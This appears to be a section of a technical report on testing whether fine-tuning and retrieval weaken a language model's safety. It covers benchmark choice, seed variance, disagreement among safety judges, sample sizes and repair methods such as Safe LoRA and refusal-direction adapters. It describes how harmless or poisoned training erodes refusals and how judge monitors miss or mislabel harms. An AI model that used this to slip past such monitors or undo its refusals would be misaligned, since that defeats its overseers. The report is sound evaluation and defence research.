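To measure how adaptation changes a model's safety, a tester runs the same benchmark on the original and adapted models and compares the scores. The difference also depends on which requests the tester chose, on chance and on the judge, and any of these can affect it more than the adaptation does.

### Choosing the requests

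Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, built a test of 1,840 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench (440), BeaverTails-Eval (700), plainly harmful requests in a larger BeaverTails collection (500), and XSTest (200). They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. For each pairing of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, using rank 16 or 64 on either two of the attention matrices or all layers. They tested each model after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 400 versions.

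Whether a model appears safer or less safe after fine-tuning can depend on which list of requests is used to test it. After training on GSM8K's maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on the 500 plainly harmful requests. SORRY-Bench includes borderline subjects such as unqualified medical advice, which may partly explain the difference.

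A long list of test requests can also include only a few on the subjects an institution cares about. SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories with ten requests each, so one changed answer moves a category's score by ten percentage points.

### Running the same test twice

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a fine-tuned model's safety score varies by chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and tested them on SORRY-Bench. When they repeated the test on a single fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7, the score differed each time, and it generally varied more than the original model's. When asked to insult Asian students, one model rebuked the user in one run and wrote xenophobic remarks in another.

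Retraining with a new seed added more variation. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Cao and colleagues also found that in 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, whether refusals counted as weakened depended on the seed.

The Llama versions were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral versions showed no clear difference. Larsen found that answers were most stable at temperature 0, and that a single run misclassified 7.6% of requests. But a test at temperature 0 does not measure the safety of an assistant that runs at 0.7, whose users can ask again. Requests that a model in Larsen's tests fulfilled at least once took a median of two attempts.

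Despite this variation, fine-tuning made the two open models substantially more harmful with every dataset. There is some doubt about which versions were fine-tuned, because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the pretrained versions.

They also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, to test whether the mechanics of fine-tuning were to blame. The resulting model complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than the original, and far less often than when it was trained on the datasets' own answers. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the new content rather than from the compression or the adapter itself.

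Commercial services are harder to test. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's website, it complied with fewer harmful requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI applies safety measures during or after training, which would hide the effect of the fine-tuning data. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, and they had to drop ten of the 440 requests.

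### Fulfilling a request and doing harm

Safety judges measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench judge, which labels whether an answer fulfils the request, and Llama Guard 3, which labels whether the answer is harmful. In models trained on Alpaca, the compliance rate was generally higher than the harm rate, because a model can comply with a bad request and still write something harmless. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults aimed at a mother-in-law who had voted for Biden. Mistral listed several, while Llama wrote a vague sentence about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge marked both answers as fulfilling the request.

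Harm rate and compliance rate can move in opposite directions. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, its harm rate fell between the first and fifth pass, while its compliance rate rose overall.

The choice of judge may help explain why two studies disagree about longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm rates usually rose in the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, and that both 8-billion-parameter models ended about where they had started. Fraser and colleagues found that scores kept rising or stayed high, but they used scores from the compliance judge, while the recovery shows up in the harm judge's labels. The studies also differ in learning rate and in most of their datasets, so the judge is probably only part of the explanation. Nobody has yet explained the recovery.

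### When a model answers "FALSE"

Two of the five datasets train a model to give very short answers. ARC has school science questions answered with a letter, and BoolQ has questions answered "True" or "False". The table shows the harm rate on all 1,840 requests for the original models and for the version that did best at each task.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
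|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k (science, with reasoning) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC (one letter) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

After fine-tuning, the models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. These labels make both Qwen models seem to have become dangerous after training on ARC. In one case, a user claimed to have murdered a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. The original Llama-3.1-8B began with a refusal but then gave tips, while the version trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE". Llama Guard labelled both replies unsafe, though "FALSE" gave the user no help.

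The low scores may be equally unreliable. Qwen3-4B's drop from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on BoolQ may be as poor an indicator of safety as its rise after training on ARC.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model. In Qwen3-4B, harm rates rose with perplexity, which suggests that the judge was scoring incoherent text as harmful. Evaluators can also rewrite the harmful requests in the format the model was trained on. A hospital whose adapter sorts messages into categories could test whether the model picks a harmful category, which is closer to the real risk than an essay question the model can no longer answer.

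### How far judges agree

Researchers usually report agreement between judges as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The correction for chance matters because most answers are harmless. Two judges that each flagged 17% of answers at random would agree on 72% of all answers. If two judges with that same flagging rate agreed on 85%, their kappa would be only 0.47.

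Indira Saravanan and Fraser found about that level of agreement for two of the three pairs of judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. ShieldGemma had a kappa of 0.47 with one of the other judges and 0.48 with the other, while those two had a kappa of 0.66 with each other. The overall trends were similar whichever judge they used, but the rates on particular subjects differed. The table gives the share of answers each judge flagged, averaged over all models and conditions.

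| Subject | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Drugs | 15.0% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checks text against four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. None is specifically about fraud, so a bank that relied on it would see almost no answers about fraud flagged as harmful, whatever its assistant wrote.

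Even a fairly accurate judge distorts low rates. The formula is in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and for harmful answers it becomes

measured rate = (true rate × share of harmful answers caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers wrongly flagged)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1%, the measured rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or 5.85%. If fine-tuning raises the true rate to 4%, the measured rate rises to 8.4%, an increase of about 44% when the true rate has quadrupled.

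Testers can reverse the formula if they know the judge's error rates, which they can estimate by having people label some of the answers. But the estimates need many labels. In one example by Lee and colleagues, with a less accurate judge, it took about 200 labelled answers to narrow the uncertainty to a range of 10 percentage points, which is still too wide to reveal a rise from 1% to 4%.

The correction can also mislead if the judge makes different errors on the two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used judges to grade exam answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, the judges were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Qwen than for Gemma, so applying one correction to both models could give a confident result in the wrong direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges also lose accuracy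 on models other than those used to validate them. An original model and its adapted version may write differently enough to cause the same problem.

### A curly apostrophe

Some testers use a simpler judge that searches each answer for phrases such as "I can't" and counts any answer without one as compliance. Paramkusham searched the first 600 characters of each answer for 24 such phrases. His list used straight apostrophes, but the models he had trained often wrote curly ones, so the search missed many refusals.

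In the first version of his study, Llama 3.2 1B's harmful compliance appeared to rise from 13.0% to 70.2% after legal training. When he rescored the same answers, recognizing both kinds of apostrophe, the rise was from 8.5% to 10.2%. The error was larger for an adapter he had trained on general safety data, which appeared to make Llama comply with 98.5% of harmful requests. The corrected figure was 10.5%. Rescoring hardly changed Gemma's and TinyLlama's results after domain training, so the error had looked like a real difference between models.

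Paramkusham could correct the figures because he had saved every answer. The second version of the paper contains a leftover copy of the old conclusion, so readers may see the 70% figure there.

### Checking a judge against human readers

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested whether a rise in harm measured by a judge model is real. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, using three seeds. They preregistered their main hypotheses. The judge model, Qwen3Guard, then labelled the answers to 291 harmful requests in each language.

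The share of Korean answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. The rise was just as large when the training data contained no Korean, so an institution also needs to test languages it did not train on.

Native Korean speakers then read answers from one of the three training runs without knowing which model had written them. The three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the judge's 14.1. One author also read two smaller samples and did not detect a rise. The damage was therefore probably real, but the judge's figure was too high.

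The judge also flagged more answers to harmless requests after fine-tuning. In Korean, the share flagged rose from 5.6% to 11.1%, which suggests that the judge was reacting partly to the fine-tuned model's writing style. Subtracting this 5.5-point rise from the average rise of 12.7 points leaves 7.2 points. The subtraction is rough because the harmless requests were worded to look dangerous and nobody read the answers to them.

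The judge's kappa against 30 human labels per language was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili. It was much less reliable in Korean, where it found the largest rise, than in English, where it found none. A repeat with IBM's Granite 4.1 3B was less conclusive, because the judge's rate for Korean answers rose from 19.2% to 40.3% but only two of four readers detected a rise. Both models are small and the study used only one judge, so the size of the overstatement may differ with other models or judges.

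### What a refusal rate leaves out

Safety refusals and abstentions are not the only replies that do no harm. Suppose someone asks the hospital's assistant how to take opioids from the ward unnoticed:

| Reply | Reason no harm is done | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | The model is unwilling | Further fine-tuning, or a relevant document |
| "The documents do not cover this" | The information is missing | A new document that contains it |
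| "FALSE" | The model can no longer write a proper answer | A better adapter, or a multiple-choice question |
| A warning, with advice on reporting thefts | The model helps only with the safe part | Further fine-tuning |

A simple refusal count scores the first two replies as equally safe and the last two as failures. A harm count scores all four as safe if the judge makes no mistakes. Neither count distinguishes between the reasons behind the replies.

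Replies like the last one are common. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found many answers that were neither refusals nor flagged as harmful, often because the model had acknowledged the danger and explained how to proceed safely. Such replies may also explain why Nikkumbh and colleagues saw refusals of harmful English requests fall by 5.3 points without a detectable rise in flagged answers.

Testers can narrow down why a model refuses by changing the documents in its context. If it still refuses when one of them contains the answer, missing information cannot be the reason. If it also answers harmless questions properly from similar documents, an inability to use them is unlikely to be the reason either.

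### How many requests are enough

Suppose the original model gives unsafe answers to 1% of requests, and the hospital wants to notice if fine-tuning raises this to 4%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of requests needed for each model is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 421

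*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation. With about 420 requests, the hospital would expect about 4 unsafe answers from the original model and 17 from the adapted one. With 100 requests, it would have only about a 28% chance of detecting the rise.

The formula assumes that the judge makes no errors. With the judge described earlier, which measures true rates of 1% and 4% as 5.9% and 8.4%, the hospital would need about 1,600 requests per model. It would also need about 420 requests on each subject it wants to assess separately.

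Collecting several answers to each request makes it possible to detect smaller differences. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But ten answers to one request give less information than answers to ten different requests, and treating them as equivalent makes a result look more certain than it is.

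Testing with more requests does not remove the variation between training seeds. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, seeds typically differed by 5 points, more than the 3-point rise the hospital is looking for. This variation matters less if the hospital tests the exact adapter it will use, but a researcher who claims that a training method is safe has to repeat the training with different seeds.

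A test that finds no significant rise in unsafe answers is weak evidence that nothing changed. If the original and adapted models each gave 4 unsafe answers to 420 requests, the true rate could still have risen by about 1.3 percentage points, which would more than double it. To show that the adapted model is about as safe as the original, the hospital has to decide beforehand how large a rise it would accept, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one.

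### What a before-and-after comparison needs

For the hospital, a trustworthy comparison would work like this:

- It runs both models with the settings staff will use, including temperature, answer length and numerical precision. In one run by Nikkumbh and colleagues, merely loading the original Tiny Aya in 4 bits raised the share of flagged answers by 2.9 points.
- It draws harmful requests from more than one list, adds some about its own work, and asks them in every language the assistant will serve.
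- It includes harmless requests, which reveal over-refusal, lost ability and a judge that flags the new writing style.
- It fixes the number of requests and the largest acceptable rise before it sees any results.
- It uses at least two judges that cover the relevant harms, and has people label a sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.
- It keeps every answer, so that it can rescore them if a judge turns out to be wrong.

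The human labels are the hardest part of the evaluation to do without, because two automated judges can miss the same problem. Only a reader who knows the language and the field can tell whether a flagged answer would have helped anyone do harm.

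## Ways to keep or restore safety after adaptation

An institution can act on the training data, the training method, the finished weights or the retrieval system. Each remedy also needs a check on task accuracy and over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests. The table orders the main remedies by where they act.

| Where it acts | Remedy | What the institution needs | Tested with retrieval |
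|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add refusals of harmful requests | Safety examples and control of the training | No |
| Prompt | Use different instructions in training and in use | Control of both prompts | No |
| Training method | Limit what fine-tuning can change | Control of the training and the original model | No |
| Finished adapter | Safe LoRA | The pretrained and chat versions of the model | No |
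| Finished model | Add a repair to the weights | The original model and sets of harmful and harmless requests | No |
| Retrieval system | Curate documents, filter text, train or steer the model with documents present | Control of the retrieval system, and for some methods the weights | Yes |

### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest remedy is to mix some harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the fine-tuning data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared this with methods from continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They gave the pretrained Llama-2-7B safety training with 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths, code or labelling film reviews.

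Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless maths problems raised harmful compliance to 66.0%. Maths training had a much smaller effect on most of the commercial chat models that Cao and colleagues tested, so this lighter safety training was probably easier to undo. The table shows the results of a harder test, in which a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

| Method | Harmful compliance: maths | Reviews | Code | Maths accuracy | Over-refusal after maths |
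|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 21.4% | not reported |
| Dark Experience Replay | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% | 72.4% | 35.5% | 23.0% | not reported |

Plain mixing worked well and cost one point of maths accuracy. Dark Experience Replay also mixes in safety examples, but it stores the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token and penalises the new model for departing from them:

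loss = task loss + λ × (new scores − stored scores)²

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. This method needed few safety examples. For 5,000 training examples, harmful compliance after maths training was 3.5% with 50 safety examples and 2.3% with 250.

Models trained with Dark Experience Replay or Lisa, which alternates between training on the task and on safety data, refused many harmless requests. After training on code, the refusal rates were 16.1% with Dark Experience Replay and 23.5% with Lisa. Alssum and colleagues did not report the rate before fine-tuning, so some of these refusals may come from the original safety training. A model that declines one in six harmless but alarming questions could be a serious nuisance in a hospital.

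Safety examples can also fail to help. On Paramkusham's three small models, safety replay, which mixes general safety data into the domain data, raised harmful compliance by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The safety data may be part of the reason, because training on them alone had made Llama 3.2 1B slightly more compliant. Replacing a model's own refusals with someone else's safety examples can evidently make the model less safe, so a hospital should test the safety data alone before mixing them with other data.

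### Using a different prompt in training and in use

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, propose a remedy that needs no safety data. The institution fine-tunes the model without safety instructions in the prompt, then adds them when staff use the model. In tests on chat models including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, this preserved refusals much better than using the same prompt for both fine-tuning and use, and the models kept most of what they had learned about the task.

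Including safety instructions in the training examples may weaken their effect, although one would expect it to reinforce them. If every example shows the instructions followed by a direct answer, the model may learn to answer whenever it sees them. Leaving them out of training preserves the model's association between the instructions and refusal.

The remedy takes almost no extra effort, but it may not work well with retrieval, because an adapter trained to read documents has to see the retrieval template in training, and the deployed system uses the same template for every question. The institution could still keep the safety instructions out of the training examples. Lyu and colleagues did not test such a system.

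### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

Other methods restrict the training itself, most simply by lowering the learning rate. Learning without Forgetting penalises changes to the model's last hidden states on the institution's own examples, so it needs no safety data. It had the lowest over-refusal rate among the protective methods in the table for which Alssum and colleagues reported one. However, its harmful compliance rates are identical with poisoned and clean data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. When the share of harmful examples increased from 10% to 20%, its harmful compliance rate after maths training rose to 55.6%, while Dark Experience Replay's stayed at 3.5%.

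Protecting individual weights worked less well. Elastic Weight Consolidation estimates how much each weight matters for safety and penalises changes to the important ones. After fine-tuning on harmless maths data, the model still complied with 44.8% of harmful requests. With code data, the method reduced harm, but the share of programming problems solved fell from 20.7% to 8.5%.

SaLoRA, a modified form of LoRA, estimates which directions in a layer's output matter most for safety and removes them from the correction the adapter adds to that output. Li and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on 5,000 Alpaca examples, after which each model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests.

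That result is weak evidence for SaLoRA. Ordinary LoRA did almost as well, with refusal rates of 95% and 99%, so there was hardly any damage to prevent. When 250 of the 5,000 examples were harmful, SaLoRA raised the refusal rate only from 4% to 16% for Llama and from 6% to 12% for Qwen. An institution that suspects its data contains harmful material cannot rely on SaLoRA to offset it.

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri propose, doesn't use LoRA. It leaves all the weights frozen and trains small edits to the hidden states while the model reads its input. Before training, it finds a set of directions that control refusal in the original model. Its training objective is

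loss = task loss + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)²

The edits can change anything else about the hidden states. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA and 0.9% to 2.0% with RefusalGuard, depending on the benchmark. RefusalGuard reduced accuracy more than the replay methods did. Accuracy was 67.0% on maths problems, compared with 76.0% for LoRA, and 64.0% on ARC's reasoning questions, compared with 70.5%.

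A separate harmfulness rating in the same results casts doubt on the near-zero rates. Between 21% and 33% of RefusalGuard's answers received the highest or nearly the highest score for harmfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 98% refusal rate. Ordinary LoRA did much worse, at 66% to 69%, so RefusalGuard probably helps, but it is unclear by how much. The comparison also lacks a measure of over-refusal.

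### Safe LoRA, step by step

Safe LoRA works on a finished adapter. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) introduced it in a paper of the same name. It assumes that the difference between a developer's pretrained and chat models shows the directions in which weights can move safely, and it checks each layer of the adapter against them:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the chat weights: V = W_chat − W_pretrained.
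2. Build a projection from V, which keeps the part of a matrix that lies in V's directions and deletes the rest: C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.
3. Apply it to the adapter's correction ΔW, giving CΔW.
4. Measure how closely ΔW and CΔW point the same way, with a cosine similarity that is 1 when they agree completely.
5. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

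Suppose safety training moved a layer's weights only along the first of two directions, and the adapter's correction is (3, 4). The projection gives (3, 0), and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Safe LoRA would keep the correction with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.7 it would replace it with (3, 0), and the model would lose what the adapter learned in the second direction.

The projected correction is still an ordinary adapter. Because ΔW is BA (leaving out the scaling), multiplying it by C gives (CB)A, so the institution only has to replace B with CB. The projection needs no training data or further training, but it does need the pretrained model, which some developers do not release.

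If chat training changed a matrix in every possible direction, even slightly, the exact projection leaves the adapter unchanged. Hsu and colleagues also give a faster version, VVᵀ divided by the overall size of V, which avoids this problem. It weights each direction by how strongly chat training changed the matrix in that direction, so it is not strictly a projection.

Chat training also teaches much besides refusal, and V contains all of it. Ponkshe and colleagues found that directions like these carry both useful skills and harmful behaviour, which suggests that keeping an adapter within them won't reliably make it safe. Alssum and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With poisoned data, Safe LoRA cut harmful compliance by about two thirds after maths training, but only from 78.3% to 72.4% after training on film reviews. It had little effect on accuracy in any of the three tasks.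 A different threshold might have reduced harmful compliance further but lowered accuracy more.

### Adding a repair to a finished model

Some institutions download a model that someone else has fine-tuned and have neither the training data nor a separate adapter, so any repair has to work on the weights as they are. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) build such a repair from the original model's refusal direction and reuse it on any model fine-tuned from that original.

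They run harmful and harmless requests through the original model and average the hidden states of each group. In each layer, the difference between the averages gives a direction *v* of length 1. The repair then changes certain weight matrices by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

This is a rank-1 LoRA adapter, so the institution can attach or remove it like any other. With λ at 0.2, it strengthens the part of a matrix's output along *v* by 20%. If a harmful request produces 5 units in that direction and a harmless one produces 1, the repaired matrix produces 6 and 1.2. This widens the gap between them but also moves the harmless request slightly towards refusal.

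The main test used eight public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, including the pretrained version and one whose developer had deliberately removed its refusals. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Measure | Original | Eight derived models | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
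| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 |

On average, the repair recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost, or about 55%, but results varied widely. Resistance to harmful requests rose above the original model's, while none of the lost knowledge came back, as one would expect from a method that only strengthens refusal. Three of the eight models got worse on average.

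The benefit shrank in larger models. The repair recovered about 10% of the average loss in four models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, but it lowered the average score by 0.4 points in four derived from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The Qwen models' score for resisting harmful requests rose by 5.6 points, while their score for answering harmless ones fell by 7.6. All these gains depend on the judges, because the three judge models all agreed on only 22.4% of the labels, and scoring the same answers with a single judge could turn a safety gain in the small models into a loss.

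Han and Takahashi also compared two earlier repairs on the Llama-3.2-1B models. RESTA, which adds a fixed safety correction to all the weights, improved resistance to harmful requests by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for their own method, but it slightly reduced over-refusal and matched their method's overall gain. SafetyLock, which changes the hidden states while the model runs, gained 5.8 points on harmful requests but lost 13.8 on harmless ones. It would have scored about as well as RESTA in an evaluation that used only harmful requests.

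Over-refusal may depend on which harmless requests the repair uses. One Llama model's score for answering harmless requests fell 4.8 points when the repair used the harmless test questions, but rose 1.2 points when it used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead. A hospital could use its own routine questions in the repair, though none of these studies tested that.

A related method is meant to act only when the input is harmful. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find the part of each weight matrix that is most active on harmful requests and strengthen the refusal direction only there. They report a negligible change in refusals of harmless requests across medical, legal and financial models. In a preliminary test on a medical Llama-2, they strengthened the direction across whole matrices, and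 the original model's refusal direction worked better than the one found in the fine-tuned model. The original direction cut the success rate of adversarially worded requests from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's direction cut it to 25%. The unrepaired model already refused all the ordinary harmful requests, so this test provides little evidence about repairing more badly weakened models.

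### Whether any remedy works across models

Most of these studies use their own damaged models and judges, so their figures are not comparable. Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that runs different remedies on the same models with the same tests. The table compares three of the remedies by average refusal rate on seven lists of harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
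|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task Arithmetic adds a safety correction to the fine-tuned model's weights in seconds. The correction is the difference in weights between the original model and a copy given extra safety training. SafeGrad takes hours because it repeats the fine-tuning, removing the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. NPO trains the fine-tuned model to make harmful answers less likely, so it needs examples of such answers.

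All three repairs helped in every row of the table, but many of the repaired models refuse far more than the original did. The smaller Llama's refusal rate was 99.1% after NPO, compared with 78.1% for the original model. That could be a real improvement, or the model may now refuse almost anything alarming. SafeTune includes a separate over-refusal test, but Seth and colleagues do not report its results for these repairs, so readers can't tell which from the table.

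The table also covers only Llama models. Across model families, the three best weight repairs gave results within 0.3 percentage points of one another, but this similarity doesn't show how well they work. Seven methods that act during training, including Lisa, barely beat ordinary fine-tuning, and their refusal rates across families did not exceed 22%.

Lisa's results differed so much between two studies that it shouldn't be judged on one alone. In the Llama-2 tests by Alssum and colleagues, it cut harmful compliance to between 1.2% and 6.6%. Li and colleagues also used data in which about a tenth of the examples were harmful, but they trained newer Llama and Qwen models for 20 passes instead of three. In their tests, Lisa lowered the share of harmful answers only from about 90% to 78%.

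Even a remedy that works needs adjusting to each model. On a Llama-3.2-3B trained on patient consultations, Task Arithmetic at full strength reduced the refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 13.5% and accuracy on medical exam questions to 20.7%. At a fifth of that strength, it instead raised the refusal rate to 72.0% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 50.0%. SafeMerge, which adjusts only the layers that have moved away from the safety directions, also reached 72.0%, with 53.1% on the exam. Neither method restored the original model's refusal rate of 87.0%.

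A repair that makes a model refuse more general harmful requests can still miss harms specific to the model's use, as happened with the credit-risk assistant. Combining a weight repair with steering (adjusting the hidden states as the model runs) raised refusals of general harmful requests to 97.5%, above the original model's 91.5%. But 83.3% of the repaired assistant's answers to the fair-lending requests still justified a decision by a protected attribute, compared with 66.7% for the original model.

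No remedy has a good record across model families, kinds of data and measures of over-refusal. Mixing in safety examples is a reasonable first choice for an institution that does its own training, provided it tests those examples first. If the model is already trained, a weight repair takes little enough compute to try at several strengths. All the comparisons in SafeTune come from single runs, so small differences between methods are not a good reason to choose one over another.

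### Remedies for a system with retrieval

Removing harmful documents solves only part of the problem, because most unsafe answers in An and colleagues' tests came from harmless passages. Curation is more useful for controlling who can retrieve which documents. A hospital can make its toxicology guidelines available to pharmacists and leave them out of an assistant for visitors, although the visitors' assistant then loses the correct answers in those guidelines too.

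Filters can check the question, the passages or the answer. A question filter can stop a request before the search begins, but it may also block a nurse's legitimate question about morphine. Filtering passages hardly reduced harm in the search agent that Zhan and colleagues tested. An answer filter can catch harmful details whether they came from a document or from the model's memory. It should probably check the question and answer without the passages, because attached passages changed filters' labels in tests by She and colleagues. The two methods they tried for making filters more robust to passages helped only slightly.

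System instructions are easy to add but unreliable. Telling the model to use only the retrieved documents doesn't help when one of them contains the harmful answer. Yu and colleagues found that search agents remained less safe even when the prompt included safety instructions.

The most direct approach is to train the model for safety with retrieval switched on. *SafeSearch* (Zhan et al.) trains search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding safe and useful final answers, with an extra penalty for harmful search queries and a bonus for safe ones. This cut harmful answers by more than 70% across three lists of requests, and the agents answered ordinary questions about as accurately as agents trained only for accuracy. This method has the best evidence of the remedies here for a system with retrieval. But it requires far more computation and expertise than attaching a filter, and the agent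 can learn the mistakes of the safety judge that supplies part of the reward.

Maskey and colleagues address the opposite problem, where a model refuses harmless questions when some retrieved passages are harmful. Their method shifts the model's hidden states towards states that lead to safe, helpful answers. On their own benchmark, it reduced over-refusal while preserving legitimate refusals.

This steering and a repair adapter have opposite effects on refusal. A repair that strengthens refusal may make the model react to harmful text in a retrieved passage as well as in the question, which could worsen over-refusal in a pharmacy or a fraud department. Steering towards answers could undo part of the repair. A hospital that wants both would have to choose their strengths together, testing harmful and harmless questions with its own documents in the context.

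## When an audit of the original model still holds for the deployed system

Suppose the hospital chose its model because it passed the developer's safety tests, then connected it to the hospital's guidelines and attached the adapter trained on staff replies. Concluding that the assistant is safe because the model passed requires three assumptions that people seldom state: the assistant runs the weights the developer tested, it reads inputs like those in the tests, and the tests covered the harms the hospital cares about.

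### Which premise fails

With retrieval, the premise about inputs no longer holds, because the developer mostly tested short requests with no other text, while the assistant reads a template and several pages of guidelines before the request. LoRA changes the model's weights, so the premise about weights is false for every question the assistant answers, including those that retrieve nothing.

The size of a weight update is a poor guide to whether an audit still applies, so an institution can't rely on an audit just because its adapter changes the weights only slightly. Nikkumbh and colleagues took one of their adapters for Tiny Aya, trained on harmless instructions, and built two random updates that were just as large in every part of the model. The trained update raised the share of Korean answers flagged as harmful by 14.1 percentage points. The random updates changed it by +0.3 and −0.3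 points, which is no detectable change. The effect evidently depends on the direction in which an update moves the weights.

The premise about harms can fail even when the model has not been adapted. The original model behind the credit-risk assistant described earlier refused most general harmful requests but very few that broke fair-lending rules. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) listed types of harmful content for financial firms, including some that general lists leave out, such as disclosing confidential information, financial misconduct and breaches of impartiality. Open-source safety filters missed most of these risks when the team ran them on examples from its own adversarial testing. Audits often use the same kind of filter to judge answers, and they will count any harmful answer the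 filter misses as safe.

### What 500 clean answers prove

Suppose the developer's audit put 500 harmful requests to the original model and found no unsafe answers. If the model's true rate of unsafe answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 500 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

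Dividing 3 by the number of requests is a common shortcut that gives the same answer. The bound holds only for requests like those in the audit, and it assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches only 90% of unsafe answers, the bound rises to about 0.66%.

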